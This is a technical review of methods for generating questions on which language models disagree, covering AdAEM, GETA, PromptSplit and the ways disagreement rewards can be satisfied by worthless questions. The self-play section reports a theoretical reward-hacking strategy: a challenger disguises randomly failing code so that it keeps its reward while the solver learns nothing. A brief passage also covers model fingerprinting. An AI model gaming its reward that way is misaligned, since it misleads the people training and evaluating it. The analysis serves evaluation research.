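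| Security in the question | Security in model 1 | Security in model 2 | Between models | From the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.102 | 0.470 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Both models reject the emphasis on security in the bottom row's question, so it does not separate them. That shared rejection alone earns it 78% of the score of the question that divides them.

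The program cannot read a closed model's distribution over values, so Duan and colleagues bring in the text of the response as well. They maximize the divergence between the models' joint distributions of values and text. This is also a JSD, but a larger one:

JSD(values and text) = JSD(values) + what the text reveals about the model once the values are known

A high joint score does not imply that the models' values differ. Two models that always express the same values in different words could score ln 2 on the joint measure and zero on values. The paper justifies the step by correctly observing that the models' value distributions match when the joint divergence is at its minimum, but the system maximizes the divergence.

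The logarithm inside the joint divergence splits into four parts. With v for the values, y for the response and p_M for the average of the models, they are

log pᵢ(v | y) + log pᵢ(y) − log p_M(v | y) − log p_M(y)

A response therefore raises the score if it clearly expresses its values and is a natural reply for model i. It also raises the score if the models on average would be unlikely to express those values or write that text.

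For disentanglement, the paper replaces the JSD with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The paper calls this distance a lower bound on the JSD, but it is an upper bound. For example, distributions of 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 have a total variation distance of 0.2 and a JSD of only 0.020. The replacement is still reasonable because the JSD is always at least half the square of the distance, so a large distance guarantees some divergence.

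In practice, the program counts values instead of estimating probabilities. For each pair of models, it divides the number of values that either model expresses by the number that both express. The printed formula becomes infinite when two models share no values. If the divisor was meant to be at least 1, two models that each express three values would score 1 when the values are the same, 5 when they share one and 6 when they share none. The program sums these scores over all pairs, then adds smaller terms for differences in wording and for answers that express many values. The printed formula subtracts the disentanglement term, though the objective adds it. The public *AdAEM* code should show whether the divisor has a minimum of 1 and which sign the program uses.

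The objective is a JSD plus an average of JSDs, but the search is guided by a different kind of score, which is not capped at ln K and tends to rise with the number of values that each model mentions. The program also cannot subtract within-model uncertainty, because it takes only one response from each model. Duan and colleagues defend using one response with a test in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 800 questions several times. The value labels of two responses to the same question overlapped by 86% on average. But the search also relies on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and their answers may vary more.

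### Improving questions through the prompt

Duan and colleagues started with 1,535 general questions, which they call topics, drawn from a collection of arguments and from psychological questionnaires. Each round of the search has five steps.

1. The program picks a topic. It favours topics whose questions have scored well, but adds a bonus of √(2 ln B / C), where B is the total number of rounds and C is how often it has tried the topic.
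2. A language model reads the general question and up to five specific questions on the same topic, each with its score. It looks for a new legal, regional or historical fact, then writes a yes-or-no question of fewer than 20 words about it.
3. The program drops the question if it is too similar to existing ones.
4. Four cheap models answer it. A language model reads their reasons, the value labels and the score, suggests improvements and rewrites the question. This repeats for as long as a rewrite raises the score by more than 0.5.
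5. Nine models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer the final version. Their answers give the final score, and the question becomes available as an example for later rounds.

The question generator improves only because its prompt contains better examples. No model's weights change, so deleting the examples would undo the improvement. This also makes it easy to substitute a newer generator. Duan and colleagues found that GPT models with later training data wrote questions about later events.

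It is hard to tell how much the choice of topics contributed. The detailed version of the algorithm tries every topic once before repeating any, and the stated budget of 1,500 rounds would run out before it had tried all 1,535 topics. However, Duan and colleagues report that longer searches concentrated on fewer topics, and they combined several runs, so they probably used other settings too. The resulting 12,310 questions mention 106 countries.

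### Whether the questions separate models better

Duan and colleagues compared their AdAEM questions with three other sets: a 57-question survey designed for people, 40 questions from ValueBench and 4,561 from ValueDCG. They gave all four sets to GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4. On ValueDCG, the models' scores were close together. The survey produced nearly the same profile for every model, with power and universalism equally important, although Schwartz's theory treats these values as opposed. ValueBench distinguished between values but not between models. The AdAEM questions produced visibly different profiles for the four models.

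This comparison favours AdAEM because all four models were among the nine whose answers were used to score its questions. The search kept questions on which these particular models differed, partly by chance, so the difference would probably be smaller on new models. ClarifyDelphi's ranking method has the same problem, because the paper reports the same scores that the method used for selection. A fairer test would compare the question sets on models not used in the search.

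The scoring may also widen the gaps between models. For each question and value, TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, treats the models that express the value as having beaten those that don't. A model's final score is its estimated chance of beating the others, so a small but consistent difference can become a large gap. Crediting the questions with the whole effect would require scoring the baselines the same way.

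*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that language models agreed more with each other, and with human labels, when they ranked texts by how strongly they expressed a value than when they rated them. On a scale from −10 to 10, some models gave strongly positive ratings to texts that others rated strongly negative. AdAEM's rankings still depend on yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o, which were about 93% accurate on similar material and 87% on other datasets. Each answer has three reasons, and AdAEM counts a value as expressed if any of them is labeled as expressing it. If 7% of labels for absent values are wrong, about one absent value in five will be marked as present.

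Two graduate students also rated 50 pairs of questions on a scale from 1 to 3. Each pair had one general question written by people and one from AdAEM. The AdAEM questions scored higher on average for controversy (2.47 against 1.88) and for how well they bring out values (2.46 against 1.87), and slightly higher for reasonableness (2.85 against 2.67). These ratings suggest that the search did not produce nonsense, but they measure how divisive the questions look to people, not how much models disagree on them.

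Duan and colleagues also tested whether the scores respond to a known change, by instructing o3-mini to reflect one value at a time. On average, its score for that value rose from 76 to 99, while its scores for opposing values fell from 76 to 41. The measure clearly detects a value that a model has been told to express, but this test doesn't show whether differences between uninstructed models are real. Those differences can be large. On tradition, for example, o3-mini scored 98.8 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.1. When the questions were randomly split into five parts, scores were fairly consistent across the parts, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency. But a consistent score could still reflect a habit of phrasing that the labelling model mislabels as a value.

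Duan and colleagues then profiled 16 models and found that those from the same family tended to have similar values. This would be expected if the questions measure something real, but shared phrasing would also produce it. The profiles also changed with the subject. GLM-4 gave security a low priority on technology questions and a high one on questions about belief, so a single overall profile can hide large differences between subjects.

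None of these models is current. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) covers ten more recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It collects 1,440 responses from each model to questions that set values against each other. Asking such questions is a simpler way to avoid ones that every model answers alike, because a model cannot endorse both sides equally.

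### Questions matched to a model's level

*Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related concern, that models outgrow fixed safety tests or are trained on the questions. Its system, GETA, generates questions about social bias, ethics and toxicity. Unlike AdAEM, GETA treats each response as either conforming to human values or not, so it needs a judge that can classify responses correctly.

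GETA borrows from exams that adapt to each student. These exams rely on item response theory, which gives the probability of passing a question as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(a − b)))

Here a is the model's level, b is the question's difficulty and c is its *discrimination*, how sharply the model's chance of passing rises with its level. A model passes half the time when a equals b. Suppose b is 0.5, and two models have levels of 0 and 1. If c is 1, they pass 38% and 62% of the time. If c is 3, they pass 18% and 82% of the time, so the question separates them much better.

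To measure a model's level quickly, GETA needs questions with high *Fisher information*, which is c²p(1 − p) for this formula. It therefore requests questions with fairly high discrimination and a difficulty equal to the current estimate of the model's level. The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the argument for R-Zero's reward.

Fisher information is closely related to the JSD. If the levels of two models differ by a small amount δ, the JSD between their results on a question is approximately

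c²p(1 − p)δ² / 8

In the example with c = 1, this gives 0.031, and the exact JSD is 0.030. GETA thus chooses questions that best separate a model from others at almost the same level, while AdAEM is meant to divide a whole group. GETA also places every model on one scale for each type of question, so it cannot represent two models that are equally good but express different values, a difference AdAEM is designed to find.

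The question generator is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It learned to write questions with a requested difficulty and discrimination from 5,000 existing questions of each type. In each of ten rounds, it writes 100 questions for each of the eight models under test. All eight answer them, and the program estimates each question's actual difficulty and discrimination. For each model, the program uses the ten questions closest to the requested values to update its estimate of that model's level. Questions that miss the requested values by a wide margin become training examples, labelled with their actual values.

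Training updates the generator's weights through imitation rather than a reward. The generator learns what easy questions look like from the ones that turn out to be easy. Training doesn't raise a question's probability just because it scored well, so the generator is less likely to learn to exploit errors in the score.

Jiang and colleagues correlated GETA's results with public safety leaderboards, results on new questions of the same kind, and results on questions of a different kind. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1.

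| Version | Leaderboards | Same kind | Different kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETA | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.793 | 0.875 |
| Generator not updated during the test | 0.866 | 0.949 | 0.790 | 0.868 |
| Fixed pool of questions | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| Simpler estimation of levels and difficulty | 0.431 | 0.527 | 0.505 | 0.488 |

Writing new questions added less than 0.02 to the average, and the fixed pool did better on a different kind of question. With only eight models, differences this small are uncertain. The method used to estimate levels and difficulty mattered far more than writing new questions.

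GETA did find one difference that the existing tests had missed. Those tests rated the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as much less biased than the 7-billion-parameter version, but GETA rated the smaller model as less biased. Jiang and colleagues examined the responses and found that 81% of the larger model's were biased, compared with 40% of the smaller model's. They suggest that the larger model followed instructions too readily, choosing between two biased options when prompted to.

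### Finding divisive prompts without writing any

A designer can also look for disagreement in prompts that already exist. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) compares two models' outputs on the same large set of prompts and looks for categories of prompt on which the models differ. The method works for text and images and needs only the outputs and an embedding model, which turns each prompt and output into a vector so that similar items are close together.

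PromptSplit calculates the similarity of two prompt–output pairs by multiplying the similarity of their prompts by the similarity of their outputs, so two pairs are close only if both parts are similar. It then builds a matrix for each model that describes how the model's pairs cluster, and subtracts one matrix from the other. In the resulting matrix, the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues point to groups of prompts that the model under test treats differently from the reference model.

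Suppose 5% of the prompts are very similar questions about actors. If the tested model gives the same reply to all of them and the reference model gives quite different replies, the group has an eigenvalue of about 0.05. If both models give the same reply, the two contributions cancel. Because the eigenvalue depends on the group's share of the prompts, large groups rank above small ones, and a rare but serious difference may be far down the list.

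Lotfian and colleagues gave 20,000 factual questions to Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. One group that stood out was questions about who played a part, such as Kelly in *Saved by the Bell*. Qwen 3 kept answering these with "Morgan Freeman", and it often answered questions about American presidents with "Franklin D. Roosevelt". Gemma 3 gave a variety of names, many of them also wrong. The method had found the answers Qwen 3 defaults to when it can't produce the right one. This is a real difference between the models, but it does not show which one has more factual knowledge.

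In a test with a known answer, the researchers swapped coloured and grey images of digits for 10 of 20 prompts, and PromptSplit identified all 10. Unlike a JSD computed for each question, PromptSplit doesn't need many replies to the same prompt, because random variation largely averages out across similar prompts. But it compares only two models at a time and misses any difference that the embeddings don't capture.

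The exact calculation took 903 seconds for 10,000 images, and its running time grows with the cube of the sample size. An approximation took 158 seconds for the same number of images and 207 seconds for 30,000. The approximation's mathematical guarantee is loose. At the main setting, with both models weighted equally, it allows a combined error of about 0.25 in the eigenvalues at 95% confidence. The largest eigenvalue shown in a comparison of two image models was only 0.065, so the digit test is better evidence than the guarantee that the method works.

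*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a less mathematical method. A language model writes down how two models' responses differ on each of 1,000 real user prompts, and a program groups these descriptions. Neither method can find a subject the models disagree on if none of its prompts cover it.

### Choosing, rewriting or training

A program can use a disagreement score to choose the best questions from a fixed pool, to guide a language model in rewriting questions, as AdAEM does, or to train the generator by reinforcement learning.

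No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the last of these to separate named models, though an example may exist under another name. Selvendran and Zhang rewarded their challenger when three named solvers disagreed, but they wanted good training problems and did not test whether the questions identify the solvers. The work closest in purpose is on *fingerprinting*, or identifying the model behind an anonymous service. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward identifying models accurately in few queries, but the trained program picks from 50 prepared queries and doesn't write its own. *AdaptPrint* (2026) generates new probes based on the target's earlier responses, but it works by matching responses and doesn't train a generator on a reward. Any stable difference is enough for fingerprinting, even a favourite phrase, so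 a good fingerprinting question may reveal nothing about a model's values.

The three approaches differ in cost and in how hard they push on the score.

| Approach | Access to the generator | What needs scoring | How far it can push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n | None, if the pool exists | Each candidate once | Makes a question at most n times as likely |
| Rewriting through the prompt | Ability to send prompts | Several versions of each question | Until rewrites stop raising the score |
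| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Every question written during training | Multiplies relative probabilities by e^(difference in reward ÷ λ) |

Choosing questions from a pool is the easiest method to control, because a person can read the whole pool in advance. If the program instead samples 14 candidates from a generator and keeps the best, no question can be more than 14 times as likely to be used as it would be with a single sample.

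Rewriting has no such fixed limit, since each round starts from the best questions of earlier rounds, but the unchanged language model and its instructions help keep the questions short and sensible. The approach also suits closed models, but it requires a lot of scoring. In AdAEM, nine models answer the final version of each question, and each answer includes three reasons, each of which is checked against ten values. For 12,310 questions, that makes about 111,000 answers and 3.3 million labels, not counting the rewrites.

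Reinforcement learning can change the generator's questions much more. In the formula, λ is the weight of the penalty for drift from the starting model. If training reached its optimum with λ at 0.1, the probability of a question relative to one that scored 0.5 lower would grow by a factor of 148. With λ at 0.05, the factor would be about 22,000. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, but lowering the penalty would probably still produce a very different set of questions. Most of the computation happens during training. If 200 updates each used 128 questions, and three models answered every question ten times, training would take 768,000 answers. Afterwards the generator could write new questions without running the answering models.

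There is little direct evidence on which approach gives the best questions. In ClarifyDelphi, ranking 14 candidate questions gave higher scores than training the generator with reinforcement learning, but people preferred the trained generator's questions. In GETA's experiments, a rival method trained by reinforcement learning to select questions ranked GPT-4 last of eight models on both ethics and toxicity. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this method had too little data, since it had 5,000 questions of each type and may need over 60,000. A useful experiment would give all three approaches the same starting generator, score and number of answers, then test the resulting questions on models that none of the approaches had used.

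## How a disagreement reward can be satisfied by worthless questions

Reinforcement learning can make a high-scoring kind of question thousands of times more likely, so worthless questions that score well can come to dominate the generator's output. Several kinds of worthless question do score well, because models answer differently for many reasons that are of no use to a designer. A disagreement reward can also miss questions well worth asking, because it is zero when every answering model makes the same mistake.

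### Questions with no single answer

"Who won the Open in 2019?" has at least two good answers. Shane Lowry won golf's Open Championship, and Rafael Nadal won the men's singles at tennis's US Open. If one model always answers Lowry and another always answers Nadal, their JSD is 0.693, the highest possible for two models, although both might answer correctly if the question specified the sport. If each model gave each answer half the time, the JSD would be zero. Subtracting within-model uncertainty therefore removes the effect of ambiguity only when each model divides its answers between the two readings.

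Models often pick one reading of an underspecified question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that they can pick it arbitrarily and answer confidently, so their measured uncertainty is lower on these questions than on questions they get wrong. If all the answering models pick the same reading, the question earns no reward. Training would therefore favour wordings that different models read differently.

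*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) treats confident disagreement within a group of models as a strong sign of missing knowledge when they answer questions about music recordings. This inference is safe only if the question has one answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that measures based on groups of models or on repeated samples are guaranteed to correlate with missing knowledge only when the question is unambiguous. In the accompanying experiments, the measures' performance fell almost to chance on ambiguous questions.

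Unanswerable questions cause a similar problem. If the question is what Dana's neighbour had for breakfast, one model may always guess toast and another porridge. A validity check, in which a separate model rejects questions without a clear answer, should catch many of these, but it requires at least one extra call per question. A check that accepts only questions with a single correct answer would also reject most of AdAEM's questions about political disputes, where the designer wants to measure the disagreement. For value questions, the check should only require that the wording has one clear meaning.

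*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a more precise test, which measures how much a model's answers differ between several clarified versions of a question. A large difference suggests that the original question was ambiguous. With several answering models, a designer could calculate the JSD between the models' answers to each clarified version and reward the average. The models would probably agree about the Open once the question named the sport, and the reward would disappear. With four clarifications, three models and ten replies from each, this takes 120 replies per question instead of 30.

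### Answers that come down to chance

A reward that counts only votes is high when models are close to guessing, so a generator could score well by asking for something random. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a similar strategy in software, where a challenger plants bugs and a solver repairs them. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. It could get that reward indefinitely by adding code that fails at random at the right rate and disguising it so the solver can't find it, while the solver learned nothing.

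Requiring the same code to produce the same result every time doesn't fully solve this problem, because the challenger can compute the "random" number from the text of the solver's program, which differs between attempts. According to the analysis, which is theoretical, even a very capable challenger might not find this strategy if it didn't understand its own situation.

An equivalent question in words is "Write a short explanation, then answer yes if it has an even number of letters." If every model answers yes about half the time, their true JSD is close to zero, even if their votes often differ. "Pick a whole number below a million" is harder to handle, because nearly every reply may be different. Identical models would score close to the maximum unless the program applied the shuffling correction.

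In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) subtract within-model uncertainty without sorting replies into classes. They rate each pair of replies for similarity in meaning. The score is the average similarity between two replies from one model, minus the average similarity between that model's replies and those of other models. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5. If both are 0.4, the score is zero, because the model's replies differ from other models' replies no more than they differ from each other.

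Small samples inflate this score too. The printed formula also compares each reply with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. With ten replies, a tenth of the within-model comparisons are self-comparisons, so identical models with a true similarity of 0.4 would score 0.06 instead of 0. Leaving out the self-comparisons would remove the bias.

Any such subtraction requires several replies from each model to the same question. Generating ten replies from each model takes ten times as much compute as generating one, and during reinforcement learning the program must do this for every question the generator writes.

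### Weak and overconfident models

If one answering model is much weaker than the others, the generator can earn a reward with any question the weak model gets wrong. Suppose two models always give the right product of two large numbers, and a third always gives the same wrong one. The JSD is then 0.637, even though the problem is easy for the strong models. The generator could write endlessly many such problems.

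Selvendran and Zhang do not report how often the smaller Llama model was the odd one out. Counting this would require only the answers that the program had already collected.

Overconfidence can also make a small difference between models look large. If two models give yes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their JSD is 0.020. If the same models are overconfident and give 0.99 and 0.01, the JSD is 0.637, about 30 times as high, although neither model has more evidence.

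*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) assumes that models are *calibrated* in order to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.6, 60% of them are right. The paper cites studies that found good calibration in pretrained language models in several settings, but answering models have usually had further training, which may change their calibration.

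Hamidieh and colleagues set three conditions for a group of models used to measure disagreement. The group should cover a wide range of plausible answers, no two models should be near-copies, and each model's weight should reflect its credibility. They chose five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, and weighted them equally because they performed similarly. The group of models that Selvendran and Zhang used breaks the second condition, since two of its three solvers have identical parameters, and it may also break the third condition.

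A designer could also require the disagreement to survive the removal of any single model. With four models, a three-to-one split would earn nothing, but a two-to-two split would still earn a reward. The requirement would discard some valuable questions that only one model answers correctly. Using varied models also takes more compute. Selvendran and Zhang estimate that using three solvers instead of one roughly tripled the GPU-hours and added about eight minutes to each batch.

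### Differences of style

Two models can give the same answer in different formats, and a token-by-token comparison of their text will register a difference. A February 2026 test in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* shows how much such differences can dominate a comparison. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues wanted to find differences in behaviour between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

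They had one version reply to real user prompts, then fed each reply to both versions and compared the probabilities that the two gave to the next token at every position. The score was

KL divergence ÷ (entropy of version 1 + entropy of version 2)

They approximated the KL divergence from the 20 most probable tokens. Dividing by the entropies was meant to pick out positions where the versions disagree rather than positions where both are unsure. At the highest-scoring positions, they sampled 20 short continuations from each version and had a language model describe the differences.

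Most of these differences were in formatting or minor wording. In one example, all 20 continuations from one version opened a formula with two dollar signs, and all 20 from the other used one. In another, one version always marked options with heading symbols and the other always used bold text. The researchers report that the method revealed no differences in behaviour more interesting than these.

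The formula probably contributed to this result because it divides by uncertainty. Formatting is often a fixed habit, so each model is nearly certain of a different token, while a choice between words with different meanings is usually less predictable. If one model uses a symbol with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, the score is about 40. If the probabilities of a meaningful word are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.28, about 145 times lower. The JSD, which subtracts uncertainty instead, gives 0.637 and 0.082, so it would still rank the formatting difference first, but only by a factor of about eight.

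Comparing whole replies doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The description "significantly shorter" applied to 83% of new prompts, with the copy's replies averaging 68 tokens against the original's 496. "Unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4%, though it identified the right model every time it applied. A question generator rewarded for any difference between replies could therefore earn the reward on most prompts through length alone, without eliciting the dangerous behaviour.

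The simplest remedy is to compare only the final answers, either by offering fixed options or by having another model label each reply. Labelling adds a model call for every reply and the labeller's own errors. It also hides differences in style that matter for some purposes, such as whether a model gives warnings. AdAEM's small extra reward for differences in wording brings back some of the problem.

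### One profitable template

A generator can also write questions that are individually reasonable but nearly all the same. The self-play analysis calls this a *tunnel-vision* strategy. For example, a challenger could set only long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improves. The solver will always fail at some length, so the challenger keeps its reward without changing subject. The same strategy can earn a disagreement reward if two models make arithmetic mistakes at different lengths.

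Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, tested safeguards against repetitive and invalid questions. Their question generator looks at a photograph and writes questions about it. A target model answers, and a larger model, the verifier, judges both the question and the answer. The reward is

λ₁ × (semantic diversity + lexical diversity) × V × (1 − C) − λ₂ × (1 − V)

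V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, C is 1 if the target model's answer is correct and 0 if not, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. A valid question must be grammatical, stand on its own, require information from the image and have one unambiguous answer. Since V multiplies the positive part, an invalid question can receive only a penalty.

This reward increases when models answer incorrectly and does not compare the models with one another, so a question that every model gets wrong in the same way could still receive a high reward. A disagreement reward could keep the rest of the formula and replace 1 − C with a normalized JSD, which would give that question zero reward.

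Semantic diversity is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question that the target got wrong about the same image. Lexical diversity is 1/(1 + c), where c counts earlier questions that began with the same two words. Suppose a "How many" question has a semantic diversity of 0.3. If the generator has used that opening four times, the diversity terms add up to 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. After 99 uses they add up to 0.31, so the generator gets less reward each time it returns to the same failure.

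Jain and colleagues trained the generator on 1,000 photographs, using a target model with 3 billion parameters and a verifier with 30 billion. They then removed parts of the reward. In the table, "failures" is the share of valid questions that the target got wrong, and "variety of openings" is the entropy of the questions' first two words.

| Version | Valid questions | Failures | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
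|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| No diversity terms | 89.7% | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Semantic diversity only | 87.2% | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Full reward without invalidity penalty | 75.8% | 47.5% | 0.56 | 123 |

Without the diversity terms, the generator found the most failures by reusing a few templates, such as "How many", and the openings of its questions became less varied than before training. Judged only by failure rate or validity rate, this version would have looked best. Adding the diversity terms back lowered the failure rate by 19 points and the validity rate by 6, but the questions covered more skills.

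Part of the gain in variety is automatic, because the reward and the measure both use the first two words. When the reward counted only the first word, the generator varied that word and little else, and the variety of openings stayed at 0.16. The number of skills, which rose by 18, is better evidence because the reward doesn't count it directly. Having the generator write two questions per image instead of one raised the number of skills more, from 78 to 126, with little change in the failure rate.

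The validity check has its own errors. For the reported results, Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, which they had not used in training, and compared its judgements with those of paid annotators. The model and the annotators agreed 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the target had failed. A generator trained against a verifier could learn to write questions that the verifier misjudges. Late in training, the questions also became long and indirect, with phrases such as "surface sprinkled with granular elements". Jain and colleagues interpret this as more detailed probing, but some of the failures may come from obscure wording rather than weak vision.

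*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) rewards a challenger for prompts on which the solver scores poorly, and relies on the drift penalty to keep the challenger from producing meaningless adversarial sequences. The penalty does little against templates, since "How many" questions are already quite likely under the starting model. A strong penalty also discourages unusual but worthwhile questions, and computing the penalty requires running the starting model alongside the new one.

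The self-play analysis recommends staying close to the starting model and basing questions on large, varied collections of real material. *D²Evo* (2026) does the second. In each round, it selects real problems that are moderately difficult for the current solver, and the generator uses them as references for new ones, so that its questions don't become trivial or unsolvable. *WIST*, which draws on web documents, also penalizes questions that are malformed or that a program can't verify. Both methods need a supply of suitable material, and their questions will tend to stay close to the subjects that material covers.

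### Mistakes that models share

When all the answering models give the same wrong answer to a question, the JSD between their answers is zero, so training moves the generator away from that question. Diversity terms and validity checks don't change this. It happens more often when the models' errors overlap more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

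| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HELM, a reward for disagreement between an average pair of models would miss 60% of the questions both got wrong. The other 40% would earn the reward even though neither model was right. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the developer. Replacing weak answering models with strong ones may therefore reduce worthless disagreement but leave more shared mistakes undetected.

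The comparison with random choice overstates what is special about language models, because a group of people would also converge on the more tempting wrong options. The reward is zero whatever the reason for the agreement.

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If the three models' errors are equally large on average, the number of independent forecasters that would do as well is

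3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

The study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether ordinary replies from 38 models, including GPT-5.6, can predict which pairs of models will share mistakes. They collected about 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between models in two ways. One compared the meaning of the replies. The other compressed pairs of replies together, since texts with common patterns compress to a smaller size, and adjusted for how often each character occurred.

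They then counted shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks and corrected for chance, so a score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The overlap was 0.141 for the pairs of models closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart, so models that expressed different ideas were about as likely to share mistakes. By compression distance, the overlap fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the furthest. After adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared errors was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12.

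This offers a way to choose answering models, but it requires 5,000 replies from each candidate, and the relationship is modest. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a group chosen this way makes fewer shared mistakes. Their correction also uses the other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, so it removes mistakes that nearly all models make. No choice of answering models would expose those mistakes.

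Disagreement between models can still help to find errors. Among the 5% of answers on which a model's repeated replies were most consistent, Hamidieh and colleagues found significantly higher between-model disagreement for wrong answers than for correct ones. The difference weakened as the model's own replies became less consistent, and the measure worked best on tasks with a unique correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. Models may still share many errors, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence that they are all right than disagreement is that one of them is wrong.

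Adding a language model as a verifier doesn't necessarily expose shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. In Jain and colleagues' system, the generator, the target and the verifier all come from the Qwen family, so the verifier may have missed some of the failures the system was meant to find. Finding mistakes that all the models share requires a source of answers outside the group, such as a program that runs code, a reliable document or a person, so the designer loses the convenience of working without an answer key.

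## Testing whether the chosen questions are informative

Training pushes the generator towards whatever raises the disagreement reward, so a rising reward shows only that the training worked, not that the questions are informative. Evidence about whether they are informative has to come from something that played no part in the reward, such as people's judgements, models that were not used to compute it, or a difference between models that researchers planted. For example, crowdworkers who rated ClarifyDelphi's questions did not prefer those with the highest JSD.

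### Letting people settle the dispute

One test is to find inputs on which two models disagree and ask people which model is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) did this in *Controversial Stimuli* with neural networks that recognize images. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until, for example, network A detects a 7 but no 3, and network B detects a 3 but no 7. People can't agree with both networks about the finished image, so at least one network must be wrong. Designing the image doesn't require knowing which one.

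For this pair of digits, the program maximizes

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being present. Taking the smallest of the four numbers means that the score is high only if both networks are confident. Two networks that lean slightly in opposite directions, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would score 0.6, and the researchers required at least 0.75. They would ideally have chosen images by expected information gain about which network best predicts people's responses, but considered this too difficult to compute for such networks.

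In the first experiment, 30 people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. The researchers measured how well each of nine networks predicted these ratings. A second experiment with 60 people used seven networks that classify small photographs. In both experiments, the best network had learned what images in each category tend to look like, while most of the others had learned only to assign labels. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

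The network that did best in the first experiment predicted people's responses to ordinary digits less well than the networks that only assign labels, and a different network did best on ordinary photographs. A model that does better on disputed cases may therefore not be better in everyday use.

Many of the images that two label-only networks classified differently looked meaningless to people. This is evidence against both networks, since each had confidently detected a digit. Similarly, if two language models give confident but different answers to a nonsensical question, we learn that neither recognized the question as nonsense, but not which model is better.

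*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to text. It compared nine language models. The simplest was a table of how often pairs of words occur together, and the best was GPT-2, from 2019. These models are now very old, but the results are still useful as a test of the method.

One hundred native English speakers judged which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter. A pair is controversial if one model gives a higher probability to the first sentence and another model gives a higher probability to the second. GPT-2, for instance, gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". A model called ELECTRA gave the sentence about rust a higher probability, and all ten people who saw the pair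 chose that sentence too.

On randomly chosen pairs, which the experiment included as a control, the nine models did not differ significantly, and even the word-pair table did quite well. On controversial pairs of real sentences, six of the nine models were significantly worse at predicting a person's choices than other people's choices were, and GPT-2 beat every model except RoBERTa. The number of questions doesn't explain the contrast, since each model had 90 random pairs and only 80 controversial ones. When a program rewrote sentences to make the models disagree more, the three weakest models did worse than chance.

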